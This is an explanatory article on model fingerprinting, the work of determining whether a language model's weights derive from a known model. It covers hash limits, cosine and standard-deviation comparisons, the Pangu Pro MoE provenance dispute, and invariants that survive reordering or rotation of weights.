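# Recognising a known AI model after its weights have been modified

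## Why does a file hash fail on a modified model, and what replaces it?

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its task well. Anyone who has the file can copy it, alter it and publish the result under another name. Model fingerprinting is the attempt to determine whether the weights of one model (the suspect model) derive from those of another that the examiner already knows (the reference model). Developers want this to enforce licences and trace leaks, and auditors want it to follow openly published models as they spread.

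Labels are of limited help in tracing a model's origin. On Hugging Face, the largest public host of AI models, uploaders may state which model they started from, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that the site held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026 and that more than 60% of the models document no parent. This leads to disputes over where models came from. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) recounts that an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-weight model in January 2024. The head of the French developer Mistral then confirmed that it was an internal model leaked by an employee of a partner company. In the same year, a team withdrew its model Llama3-V after outsiders showed that it was derived from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without attribution.

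### What the file contains

Most language models share one architecture, the Transformer, and their files hold the same kinds of matrices. The embedding matrix stores a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. A stack of blocks then processes these vectors. Each block has an attention part with four matrices: the query and key matrices determine how strongly a token draws on the tokens before it, the value matrix determines what it takes from them, and the output matrix transforms the result before it is added to the token's vector. Each block also has a feed-forward part, which in many current models consists of three matrices G, U and D. It turns a vector x into D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux), where σ is a simple non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Short lists of normalisation weights rescale the vectors between these parts. A final output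 matrix converts the last vector into one score per token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

In the common safetensors format, a header at the start of the file lists the name, number format, shape and position of each matrix, and the matrices' numbers follow. Each weight normally occupies 16 bits, so a model with about 7 billion weights takes up roughly 15 GB. One such model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, shrinks to 4.4 GB in a version that stores most weights in about 4 bits each.

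### Exact hashes

A cryptographic hash function computes a short string, called a digest, from a file of practically any length. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), the US government specification for these functions, requires that finding two files with the same digest be infeasible, and notes that any change to a file will very probably change its digest. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes an "avalanche effect", in which even the smallest edit produces a digest that bears no resemblance to the old one. If someone flips the last bit of a single weight in a 15 GB file, the model will in practice answer as before, but the old and new digests will match in about 128 of their 256 bits, as the digests of two unrelated files would. An examiner who compares digests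 therefore learns whether two files are identical, but not how similar they are.

Converting a Llama-type model to GGUF, the usual format for running models on ordinary computers, changes the file's hash even if every weight keeps its value. The conversion program writes a new header and reorders the rows of the query and key matrices.

In *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) hashed about 5.69 million model files on Hugging Face and found 1.18 million exact duplicates, often because users had re-uploaded an unmodified model. Finding these duplicates helps save storage, but 99.64% of the language models in their count were fine-tuned versions of others, and a file hash cannot link an altered file to its parent. The team also hashed every matrix separately, which identifies the matrices that a modifier left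 unchanged but fails for any matrix with even one altered weight.

A modified model's weights still resemble the original's. When Wang and colleagues compared related models bit by bit, most differences lay in the least significant digits of the weights, and the sign of a weight almost never changed. An examiner needs a measurement that preserves this resemblance, which a file hash does not.

Perceptual hashes do something similar for images, by shrinking a picture to a coarse grid and recording which squares are brighter than average. This relies on neighbouring pixels belonging together, but the order of the rows in many weight matrices is arbitrary, and an owner can shuffle them without changing the model's outputs. Attempts to hash weights have therefore had to use other features. *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (Yang and Chen, 2025) describes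 a hash for image-recognition networks based on the asymmetry and peakedness of the distribution of weights in successive segments of the model. Yang and Chen chose these measures because an earlier scheme assumed that weights follow a bell curve, which is not true for some common ways of initialising and training a network.

### What modification does to the numbers

Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised dataset. It can shift every weight, usually by very little, and leaves the shapes of the matrices as they were. A low-rank adapter is a cheaper variant. The modifier freezes a matrix W and trains two thin matrices B and A, whose product is added to it:

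W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights, while B and A with an inner dimension of 16 contain 131,072 together. People often publish the adapter by itself. Of 1,742 repositories that Wang and colleagues sampled, 388 were adapters of under 500 MB. An adapter file contains none of the reference model's weights, so there is nothing in it to recognise until someone adds the product of B and A to W.

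Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. Four-bit quantization allows sixteen values, and the file stores a scale for each small block of weights to fit the values to that block. Rounding changes almost every weight slightly.

Pruning removes weights. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero and keeps the matrices' shapes, while structured pruning deletes whole units or layers, so matrices shrink or disappear and the rows of the original and pruned models no longer line up. Meta built Llama 3.2-3B from a structurally pruned Llama 3.1-8B. Pruning damages a model, so developers often train it further afterwards, as *AttnDiff* (2026) points out, and the model then carries several modifications. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) examines one such chain, in which developers pruned Llama-2-7B, trained the remainder on more text to make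 Sheared-Llama, and fine-tuned that on conversations.

Merging combines several models of the same shape, matrix by matrix. Most methods amount to a weighted sum. One of them, task arithmetic, starts from a common ancestor B (here a full matrix, unrelated to the B of an adapter) and adds a share λᵢ of what each fine-tuned model Wᵢ has learned since:

W = B + Σ λᵢ(Wᵢ − B)

The result resembles all its parents, each to a different degree.

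Continued training uses the same procedure as fine-tuning on a far larger scale, so small shifts in the weights have much longer to accumulate. The mathematics model Llemma, for example, started from Llama 2 and trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the amount used to train Llama 2.

Distillation differs in kind from all of these because the developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" without copying any of the teacher's weights.

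### Fingerprints, planted marks and descent

*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a systematic survey of the field, reduces fingerprinting to two functions. Extraction computes a compact fingerprint F from the reference model. Verification measures how similar the suspect model's fingerprint is to F, and returns 1 if the similarity passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. The fingerprint has to be a property that modification largely preserves and that unrelated models lack.

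Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads, among other things, about half a million weights from each kind of matrix. Their positions depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so the tool samples the same places in any two models with the same shapes. It then computes the cosine similarity of the two samples, which is 1 when they are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The 4-bit version of Mistral-7B-v0.1 scored 0.998 against the 16-bit original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape, after the tool undid the GGUF converter's row reordering. The quantized file's SHA-256 hash would have matched neither model's hash. This was an easy case, because quantization was the only modification and no one was trying to hide anything.

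Methods of this type are passive, meaning that they use what is already in the model. The alternative is to plant a mark, for instance by training the model to give a secret answer to a secret question, or by encoding a message in the weights. Xu and colleagues observe that "fingerprinting" once referred only to passive methods, but that many authors now apply it to planted marks as well. They call the two kinds intrinsic and invasive fingerprints, respectively, while Shao and colleagues call every planted mark a watermark. Text watermarks are different, because they put a statistical signal into what a model writes and are used to trace the writing. Planted marks can survive changes to the model. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its marked models kept their mark after fine-tuning on two public datasets, and that the mark also withstood quantization. However, someone with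 access to the model has to plant the mark before release, so only passive methods can identify the many models already in circulation without one.

Whether one model counts as derived from another depends on the definition of descent. For Shao and colleagues, a model derives from another if it inherits a substantial portion of its learned parameters, and with them its behaviour. They set no figure for "substantial", so people could disagree about whether a merge with a 5% share or a model that reuses three layers qualifies. Independence is easier to define. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, call two models independent if they started from separate random weights, even if both then trained on the same data. Accordingly, a derivative is a model made by modifying the reference model's weights. The two terms do not cover every case, since two fine-tuned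 versions of one ancestor are not independent, but neither is a derivative of the other.

Under this definition, a distilled student that starts from its own random weights is independent of its teacher, however closely it imitates the teacher's answers, as Zhu and colleagues state explicitly. Comparing weights therefore won't help a developer who complains that a competitor copied a model's abilities through its answers. But a student may also start from an existing model's weights, and it is then a derivative of that model, whichever teacher it learned from. Shao and colleagues list distillation among the techniques that alter a model's parameters, which makes sense only for this second kind of student.

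### What the examiner can see

An examiner who has the weights has white-box access and can run any computation on the model. Reading weights takes little computing power. Bin Adil and Aamir's method needs only 100–300 MB of the 15 GB in a 7-billion-weight model, and takes about two minutes without a graphics processor. The examiner can also run both models on the same inputs and record their activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. This takes more computing power and normally requires the weights, though it compares what the weights do rather than the weights themselves.

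Many commercial models are available only as a service, so the examiner has black-box access, meaning they can only send questions and read what comes back. Some services return token probabilities (the model's estimates of how likely each possible next token is), or at least the highest of them, along with the text. The service draws each token partly at random from those probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers, and a single answer reveals little about the underlying distribution. The operator can also change the text without altering the weights, by adding hidden instructions, supplying retrieved documents or adjusting the randomness of the draw.

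### Counting errors

Suppose an examiner computes similarity scores between a reference model and nine others. Four of these are derivatives and score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40. The other five are independent and score 0.60, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.35, the examiner finds all four derivatives, a detection rate of 100%, but wrongly reports one of the five independent models as a derivative, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 lowers the false positive rate to zero and the detection rate to 75%.

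To compare methods without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen derivative scores higher than a randomly chosen independent model, so it is 1 when the scores separate the two groups perfectly and 0.5 when they are no better than guessing. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of a derivative and an independent model. The derivative scores higher in all but one, where it has 0.40 against 0.60, so the AUC is 19/20, or 0.95.

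A method with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the strict thresholds needed for an accusation. On LeaFBench, the benchmark of Shao and colleagues, the black-box method TRAP has a higher AUC than Model Equality Testing (0.712 against 0.654), but at a false positive rate of 1% it detects 22.7% of derivatives, while Model Equality Testing detects 35.6%. Small samples are also misleading. The zero in the example comes from five independent models, and a method that wrongly reports one independent model in ten would still score zero on five 59% of the time. Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst mistake such a tool can make, so theirs reports descent only at an estimated probability of 0.90 or more and treats anything between 0.50 and 0.90 as inconclusive.

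## What does a direct comparison of weights show?

The simplest comparison of two models with the same shape takes each weight in one and the weight at the same position in the other. For two matrices A and B with n entries each, aᵢ and bᵢ, cosine similarity is

cos(A, B) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖), where ‖A‖ = √(Σ aᵢ²)

and Euclidean distance is

‖A − B‖ = √(Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²)

Both use the same information, since

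‖A − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 ‖A‖ ‖B‖ cos(A, B)

If two matrices A and B are equally large and have a cosine of zero, the distance between them is √2, or about 1.41, times their size ‖A‖. Doubling every weight in B changes the distance but not the cosine, so an examiner who uses distance has to divide it by the size of the matrices before comparing one layer or model with another.

### What the scores should be in theory

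Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, because it starts from a model that already predicts text well and developers keep the steps small to avoid damaging it. Most use a variant of Adam, an algorithm that moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. Suppose the learning rate is 0.00001 and fine-tuning takes 1,000 steps. A weight that moved in the same direction every time would shift by about 0.01. In practice many steps cancel out, and if their directions were random, the total shift would be about √1,000 times one step, or 0.00032. For a typical weight of around 0.02, that is a change of 1.6%.

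The effect on the cosine follows from the formula. Let Δ be the change that fine-tuning makes to a matrix W, and let r be the size of Δ relative to W. If Δ has no particular relation to W's direction, then

cos(W, W + Δ) = 1 / √(1 + r²)

A change 1.6% as large as the original matrix gives a cosine of 0.9999. In the extreme case, where every weight shifts by 0.01 and the change is half as large as the original (r = 0.5), the cosine is still 0.89. It falls to 0.71 only when the accumulated change is as large as the original matrix.

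Two independent models should have a cosine close to zero. If their weights are random numbers centred on zero, the products aᵢbᵢ are positive about as often as they are negative and mostly cancel. Their sum grows only like √n, while the denominator grows in proportion to n, so the cosine is zero on average, with a typical deviation of 1/√n. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, chance alone should produce a cosine of about 0.00024 in either direction. By that standard, a cosine of 0.01 would be strong evidence of common descent.

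### What the scores are in practice

In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) tested both measures on small language models they had trained themselves, so they knew each model's ancestry. In 21 of their 45 pairs, one model was a fine-tuned, pruned or quantized version of the other, or the other with a low-rank adapter merged in. The remaining 24 paired a model with an independent one, which in three cases was a distilled student. Cosine and distance both ranked every derivative above every independent model, an AUC of 1. The cosine separated the two groups more widely, with average scores 30.7 standard deviations apart, compared with 3.9 for the distance.

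In the same paper, Thakur and Khoury compared four public base models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, with their official chat or instruction-tuned versions. Scrambling the order of units in the tuned version lowered the cosine by 0.993 for LLaMA-2, 0.949 for LLaMA-3, 0.948 for Qwen2.5 and 0.934 for Mistral. Because scrambling leaves a score near zero, the original scores must have been roughly 0.93 or higher, which agrees with the theory.

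The independently trained pairs had much higher cosine similarities than the 1/√n rule predicts. The cosine was 0.089 for LLaMA-2-7B and OpenLLaMA, which have the same shape, and 0.158 for LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For one feed-forward matrix in LLaMA-2-7B, with 45 million entries, the rule predicts 0.00015, so the measured 0.089 is about 600 times too high. An examiner who relied on the rule would have wrongly accused the makers of OpenLLaMA of copying.

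Trained weights differ from random numbers centred on zero in several ways that are common to all models. For example, normalisation weights are mostly positive and similar in size, so their cosine similarity is close to 1 even between unrelated models, unless the examiner first subtracts each model's average.

Independent models can also resemble one another for a less obvious reason, their architecture. Each block in a Transformer adds its result to the vector it received, so it learns a correction to that vector. Thakur and Khoury multiplied together the two feed-forward matrices of each block and found that, in trained models, the diagonal entries of the product are systematically shifted away from zero, usually towards negative values. This makes the products of independent models similar. In their small language models, the products of independent pairs had an average cosine of 0.027,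 ten times what chance predicts for matrices of that size, and subtracting the shared diagonal part reduced it to 0.0015. When they removed the addition from an otherwise similar network, the pattern did not develop. They suggest that linked updates to the two matrices produce the pattern during training, but regard this explanation as plausible rather than proven.

Separately trained networks may also learn some of the same features. Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, warns that units in the feed-forward parts of two independent models can come to correspond during training, and that error estimates that assume pure randomness are inaccurate for those parts.

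The cutoff between "derived" and "independent" therefore has to come from measurements. Thakur and Khoury score the reference model against independent models of the same architecture and report a relationship only if the suspect model scores higher than all of them. This cutoff does not apply to other architectures. With their own measure, the highest score of an unrelated model was 0.004 among their small language models and 0.20 among a set of even smaller networks. Suitable comparison models are also scarce, and they used seven for LLaMA-2-7B, one of the most widely copied architectures.

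### The standard-deviation profile

Entry-by-entry comparison requires matrices of the same shape, and long training gradually lowers its scores. A cruder statistic avoids both problems. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, reduce each attention matrix to one number, the standard deviation of its entries, which measures how widely the weights spread around their average. For a model with L layers, the query matrices give the sequence

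S = (σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_L)

and the key, value and output matrices give three more. Yoon and colleagues subtract the mean from each sequence and divide by its standard deviation, so that only the shape of the curve across the layers remains. Then they calculate the correlation between the sequences of two models, separately for each kind of matrix, and average the four results. If one model has more layers, they stretch the shorter sequence by linear interpolation.

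The comparison leaves out normalisation weights and biases because they are easy to manipulate. Its main score is based on attention weights because a developer who rebuilds a model may alter the feed-forward part directly.

The following invented example has four layers and uses only the query matrices. Standard deviations are in thousandths.

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Correlation with reference |
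|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20 | 24 | 30 | 26 | 1.00 |
| Derivative | 22 | 25 | 33 | 28 | 0.99 |
| Independent | 18 | 25 | 27 | 30 | 0.79 |

The reference model's values average 25, with deviations of −5, −1, 5 and 1. The derivative's values average 27, with deviations of −5, −2, 6 and 1. Multiplying the deviations layer by layer and adding the products gives 25 + 2 + 30 + 1 = 58. The squared deviations sum to 52 and 66, so the correlation is 58 / √(52 × 66) = 0.99. The derivative's weights are more spread out in every layer, but this doesn't lower the correlation because the curve has kept its shape. The independent model scores 0.79 only because its weights are also more spread out in the later layers.

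The profile changes little under further training. If training adds an unrelated change of relative size r to a matrix, the standard deviation of its weights grows by a factor of about √(1 + r²). A change of 50% therefore increases the standard deviation by 12%, while lowering the cosine between the old and new weights to 0.89. If the standard deviations of all layers grow by about the same factor, the correlation between the old and new profiles stays close to 1.

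This stability comes from discarding nearly everything in the model. A 48-layer model is reduced from billions of weights to 192 numbers, four per layer. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so these numbers contain fewer than 192 independent facts. If the layers varied independently, the correlation between two unrelated 48-layer sequences would usually be within about 0.15 of zero. But when Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

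They checked the method on models with documented origins. Llama-3.1-70B and Nvidia's fine-tuned version of it had nearly identical curves, and two reasoning models that outside groups built from Qwen2.5-7B kept its curves. They do not propose a cutoff or report how often the method would wrongly identify an independent model as a derivative, and they caution that it may fail on models with fewer than a billion weights.

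### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

The profile became known through an accusation against the Chinese company Huawei, which released the weights of its model Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. Within days Yoon and colleagues, who publish as the "Honest AGI Community", claimed that Huawei had built it from Qwen2.5-14B, a model by its competitor Alibaba. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which the feed-forward part of each block consists of many separate networks ("experts") and each token passes through only a few of them. Qwen2.5-14B is a conventional model, but developers can convert such a model into a mixture of experts by "upcycling", which means turning its feed-forward matrices into experts and continuing the training.

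The two models' profiles correlated at 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Yoon and colleagues called this a clear outlier among the twelve models. They also reported that the feed-forward profiles matched closely, and that Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba openly upcycled from one of its own smaller models, had kept its parent's attention profile in the same way.

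Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab rejected the claim in a statement on 5 July, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (Zhang Yushuo, 2025). The lab said that it had developed the model in-house and trained it from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips, rather than continuing to train another provider's model, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. It acknowledged using open-source code, which it said was properly licensed and marked. The South China Morning Post's *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* (2025) also reports that Huawei denied "incremental training" on third-party models. The accusers' analysis later disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub, but archived copies remain.

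Two models built from the same open-source code can have the same architecture, initial spread of weights and training settings without sharing any learned weights. The question is whether these similarities could produce a correlation of 0.927 between independent models.

The accusers' own data suggest that independently trained models might come close to a correlation of 0.927. Yoon and colleagues write that the profiles reflect architecture as well as training history. They found correlations of 0.4 to 0.9 within the Qwen family, which they attribute to shared infrastructure and methods. If these can produce 0.9, then 0.927 is not much of an outlier. But some Qwen models may be similar because one was built from another's weights. Zhang found, for example, that Qwen2.5-7B reuses the weights of Qwen2-7B, so the upper end of the range may not be a fair baseline for independent models.

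The feed-forward comparison answers part of the objection, because mixture-of-experts and conventional models differ most in their feed-forward layers, so a shared architecture cannot easily explain a match there. But the evidence for a match is that the curves look alike, and the only contrast shown is one pair of other Qwen models whose curves do not. Twelve models are also too few to establish how often independent developers arrive at similar profiles. The profile alone made the accusation a reasonable suspicion but did not establish that it was true.

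In August 2025, Ruichong Zhang of Tsinghua University reported a stronger test of the two models in the first version of his paper. He compared their embedding matrices, whose rows can be paired by token even if the columns are in a different order. For the 101,486 tokens in both vocabularies, he computed the rotation that best maps one model's token vectors onto the other's. Independent models may arrange words in similar ways, but there is no reason for their individual dimensions to match, so the best rotation between them should mix all the dimensions. If one model's dimensions came from the other, the rotation should be close to a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and only reorders the dimensions.

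Zhang looked for the permutation matrix that best fitted the rotation, then added up the rotation's entries at the positions where that matrix has ones. A perfect reordering of the 5,120 dimensions would give a sum of 5,120, and the two models gave 3,862. Under his formula for converting these sums into p-values, unrelated models would practically never exceed about 280. The attention matrices and the part of the feed-forward network that processes every token also matched.

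Similar design and training data do not explain this result. Zhang found no relationship between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, which have similar architectures but separate origins. He also trained four small models of identical design, using two random starting points and two datasets. Models with the same starting weights matched despite training on different data, and sharing a dataset did not make models with different starting weights match. Each model had only 291 million weights and trained on at most 12 billion tokens, so this is weak evidence about models trained on trillions, but the pairs of large independent models in his paper also showed no relationship.

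Zhang acknowledges limits to the analysis. The calculation assumes exact arithmetic, and he estimates that numerical errors could, in an unlucky case, account for half of such a sum. Half of 3,862 is still about seven times what chance could explain. The test is also symmetric, so it can't show which model came from the other. The inference that Huawei took from Alibaba rests on Pangu Pro MoE having appeared about nine months after Qwen2.5-14B. A common ancestor would also fit the numbers, but it would equally contradict Huawei's claim to have trained from scratch.

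The dispute is unresolved. Huawei denies the claim, but measurements on its published weights favour reuse, mainly because of Zhang's result. Both models are public, so other researchers can repeat Zhang's calculation. Huawei could answer it by publishing checkpoints from early in training that show random weights developing into Pangu's. Its point about open-source code, as reported, would explain a similar architecture but not thousands of dimensions that correspond one to one.

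### Why reordering defeats the cosine

Zhang lists the Pangu case under "comprehensive obfuscation", his term for a combination of changes that can include reordering. If Pangu's dimensions are Qwen's in a different order, the entry-by-entry cosine similarity between the two models would have been near zero even if Huawei had never trained the copied weights further.

Suppose, for example, that a feed-forward part has two hidden units and that its matrix U has the rows (2, 1) and (−1, 2), one for each unit. Swapping them gives a matrix with the rows (−1, 2) and (2, 1), and the sum of the products with the original is −2 + 2 − 2 + 2 = 0. The cosine is 0 and the distance is √2 times the size of the matrix, as for two unrelated matrices of equal size. Yet if the modifier also swaps the two rows of G and the two columns of D, the model's outputs do not change, because the feed-forward part adds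 the contributions of its hidden units and the order of the terms does not affect the sum.

Shuffling a matrix's entries does not change their spread, so the standard-deviation profile stays the same. But the cosine fell by more than 93% in the four public derivatives that Thakur and Khoury scrambled. Shuffling requires no training data and does not reduce the model's quality, and it can happen without intent to deceive, as in conversion to GGUF. A low cosine is therefore not evidence of independence until the examiner has ruled out a change of order.

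## What stays fixed when weights are rearranged without changing the outputs?

Shuffling the feed-forward units is one of several changes that leave a Transformer's outputs unchanged, and some others alter the weights more thoroughly. An examiner can either measure a quantity that these changes do not affect, called an invariant, or work out what the modifier did and reverse it before comparing the weights. Both methods require knowing which changes are possible.

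### Reordering and rescaling

To reorder the hidden units of a feed-forward part, a modifier chooses a permutation matrix P and replaces the part's matrices by

G′ = PG, U′ = PU, D′ = DPᵀ

The function σ acts on each entry separately, so the hidden vector has the same entries in a new order, and Pᵀ restores the original order. Each block of LLaMA-2-7B has 11,008 hidden units, which can be ordered in 11,008! ways, a number with about 39,700 digits.

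The modifier can also multiply a row of U by 3 and divide the matching column of D by 3 without changing the outputs, because Ux enters the calculation linearly. The rows of G cannot be rescaled this way because σ is not linear. Older models such as GPT-2 have no separate U and pass every hidden unit through GELU, a non-linear function, so this rescaling would change their outputs.

A second reordering affects the whole model. Since each block adds its result to the token's vector, all blocks share the same coordinates, 4,096 of them in LLaMA-2-7B. Their order is arbitrary too, but it has to be the same everywhere. If x becomes Px, the matrices applied to the token's vector (query, key, value, G, U and the final output matrix) need their columns reordered, and the matrices whose results are added to it (the attention output matrix and D) need their rows reordered:

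W′ = WPᵀ for the first group, W′ = PW for the second

The embedding matrix E, with one row per token, becomes EPᵀ.

### What normalisation allows

Most current language models apply RMSNorm between the parts of each block. It divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned normalisation weight. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *AWM* that RMSNorm is compatible with reordering the shared coordinates, reversing the signs of some, and multiplying all of them by a common factor, if the modifier adjusts the normalisation weights to match. A general rotation is not compatible, because it mixes coordinates that have different normalisation weights. Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that a rotation would destroy their method's scores, but argue that, for the same reason, it would also change the outputs of any model with ordinary normalisation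 weights.

However, a modifier can remove this obstacle by moving the normalisation weights into the next matrix. Let n(x) be the vector after division by its root mean square, and let Γ be the diagonal matrix of normalisation weights. The next matrix W then computes

W(Γn(x)) = (WΓ)n(x)

so a model that stores WΓ, with every normalisation weight set to 1, gives the same outputs. A rotation Q does not change a vector's length, so n(Qx) = Qn(x), and therefore

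(WΓQᵀ)n(Qx) = WΓn(x)

The modifier can thus rotate the shared coordinates by any Q, if the other matrices change accordingly. Normalisation weights restrict the possible changes only if they are not merged into the next matrices. Normalisation weights that all equal 1 would look suspicious, but the modifier can choose other non-zero values and divide the columns of the next matrices by them. The pruning method SliceGPT has a legitimate use for this freedom. It rotates the coordinates so that the least important ones can be deleted.

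### Changes inside attention

Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own part of the query, key, value and output matrices. For a given token, a head assigns a share aⱼ to each earlier token xⱼ and computes

W_o(Σ aⱼW_v xⱼ)

The modifier can insert any invertible matrix C between the two steps by replacing W_v with CW_v and W_o with W_oC⁻¹. C then moves outside the sum, where C⁻¹ cancels it.

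For example, take

W_v = [[1, 2], [0, 1]], W_o = [[2, 0], [1, 1]], C = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]]

where each inner bracket is a row. The new value matrix CW_v is [[0, 1], [−1, −2]]. Multiplying its entries by those of W_v and adding gives 0 + 2 + 0 − 2 = 0, so the cosine between the old and new matrices is 0. The new output matrix W_oC⁻¹ is [[0, −2], [1, −1]], and its cosine with the old one is also 0. But the product of output and value matrices is [[2, 4], [1, 3]] both before and after the change. It also keeps its singular values, about 5.47 and 0.37. These are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main perpendicular directions.

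Attention heads differ in how much attention they give each earlier token, so C cannot mix numbers from different heads. Each head of LLaMA-2-7B works with 128 coordinates, so the modifier can choose 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers per head. In models where several query heads share one value head, those query heads also share one C.

Queries and keys have a similar freedom. The score that determines how strongly token x draws on token y is (W_q x)ᵀ(W_k y), and it stays the same if W_q becomes AW_q and W_k becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀW_k. Without further restrictions, A could be any invertible matrix within a head. But most current models use rotary position encoding, which groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score for tokens at positions i and j is then

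xᵀW_qᵀR(j − i)W_k y

where R(j − i) contains the rotations for the distance between them. A has to leave this expression unchanged at every distance, and since the pairs rotate at different speeds, it can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. That takes two numbers per pair, or 128 per head instead of 16,384. Value and output matrices have no position encoding between them, so they remain much easier to disguise.

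### Comparing invariants

Products such as W_oW_v cancel the changes inside attention but still depend on the order of the shared coordinates. If the modifier swaps the two coordinates in the example, the product becomes [[3, 1], [4, 2]]. An invariant must also stay the same when these coordinates are reordered.

HuRef, which Boyi Zeng and others introduced in 2023, does so by including the token vectors. Its authors first observed that the direction of a model's full list of weights changes little after initial training, but this comparison fails after reordering. They therefore computed three tables per layer, of which the one for queries and keys is

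E W_qᵀW_k Eᵀ

with E restricted to a selection of tokens. The other two replace W_qᵀW_k by the product of the value and output matrices and by that of the feed-forward matrices. Each entry belongs to a pair of tokens, so reordering the coordinates cancels out. The calculation needs only matrix multiplications, and its cost grows with the number of tokens selected.

The choice of tokens is also a weakness. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) searched for tokens that would make the independent models Llama2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B look related. They started with random sequences, kept those that gave the highest similarity, and recombined and altered them for 100 rounds. The similarity of the models' HuRef fingerprints rose from 28% to 95%, although no weight in either model had changed. An accuser could manufacture evidence this way, so both sides would have to agree on the tokens beforehand.

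*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes GhostSpec, which needs no tokens. It computes the singular values of W_qᵀW_k and W_oW_v in every layer, keeps the largest, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and averages the squared differences between two models. If the models have different numbers of layers, an alignment algorithm finds the best in-order match between their layers, penalising skipped ones. Singular values do not depend on the order of rows and columns, so swapping the coordinates in the example leaves them at 5.47 and 0.37.

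The singular values of single matrices would not be enough, because rearranging the weights can change them. In the example, C is a rotation, so W_v keeps its singular values of 2.41 and 0.41. If C doubled the first coordinate instead, they would become 4.56 and 0.44. Wang and colleagues tested this on the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B after rescaling and reordering its weights. A version of GhostSpec that used the four attention matrices separately scored the altered copy at 0.259 against the original, far below the threshold of 0.85. With the two products, the score was 0.976, the highest value the formula can give. The random reordering affected only feed-forward units, which GhostSpec does not use, so only the changes to the attention matrices tested the method.

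Extracting a GhostSpec fingerprint took 31 seconds for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 132 seconds for one with 8 billion, on one consumer graphics card. Comparing the stored fingerprints of two 7-billion-weight models took 0.24 seconds. Pangu Pro MoE's fingerprint was most similar to those of Qwen2.5-14B and a fine-tuned version of it. This agrees with Ruichong Zhang's result, but Wang and colleagues describe the similarity only as a potential connection that needs further evidence.

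Caution about matching singular values is reasonable because they show how much a matrix stretches space but not in which directions, so very different matrices can have the same ones. A second GhostSpec score, which compares only the average singular values of successive layers, gave the unrelated models Qwen2.5-3B and MiniMA-3B a similarity of 0.6097, just under its threshold of 0.61.

SELF, by Zhang and colleagues, uses eigenvalues as well as singular values. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it does not change. SELF takes the 256 largest singular values of W_qᵀW_k and the 256 largest eigenvalues of W_qW_kᵀ in each of the first eight layers. Replacing W_q by AW_q and W_k by (A⁻¹)ᵀW_k turns W_qW_kᵀ into A(W_qW_kᵀ)A⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. The fingerprint has 4,096 numbers, and the distance between two models is the sum of the absolute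 differences between their fingerprints, with a threshold of 24. SELF decomposes far fewer layers than GhostSpec, so it should also take minutes at most.

Zhang and colleagues tested SELF on OPT-1.3B. The fingerprint changed by 0.0049 when they reordered the shared coordinates throughout the model, and by 0.0259 when they applied random invertible matrices to the queries and keys of the first eight layers. The model's next-token scores changed by less than 0.001 in both tests, so the remaining differences are rounding errors. They could use any invertible matrices because OPT has no rotary position encoding. The changes possible in a Llama-type model are a special case of these.

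### Centered residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury use the feed-forward part. For each block they compute M = DU, and then remove the component along the diagonal that independently trained models share:

R = M − (tr(M)/d)I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, d is the number of shared coordinates and I is the identity matrix. They call R, scaled to length 1, a centered residual signature. To compare two models, they match the blocks to maximize total similarity, then average the cosine similarities between matched signatures. Reordering the hidden units turns DU into DPᵀPU, which equals DU, and the rescaling of U and D also cancels in the product.

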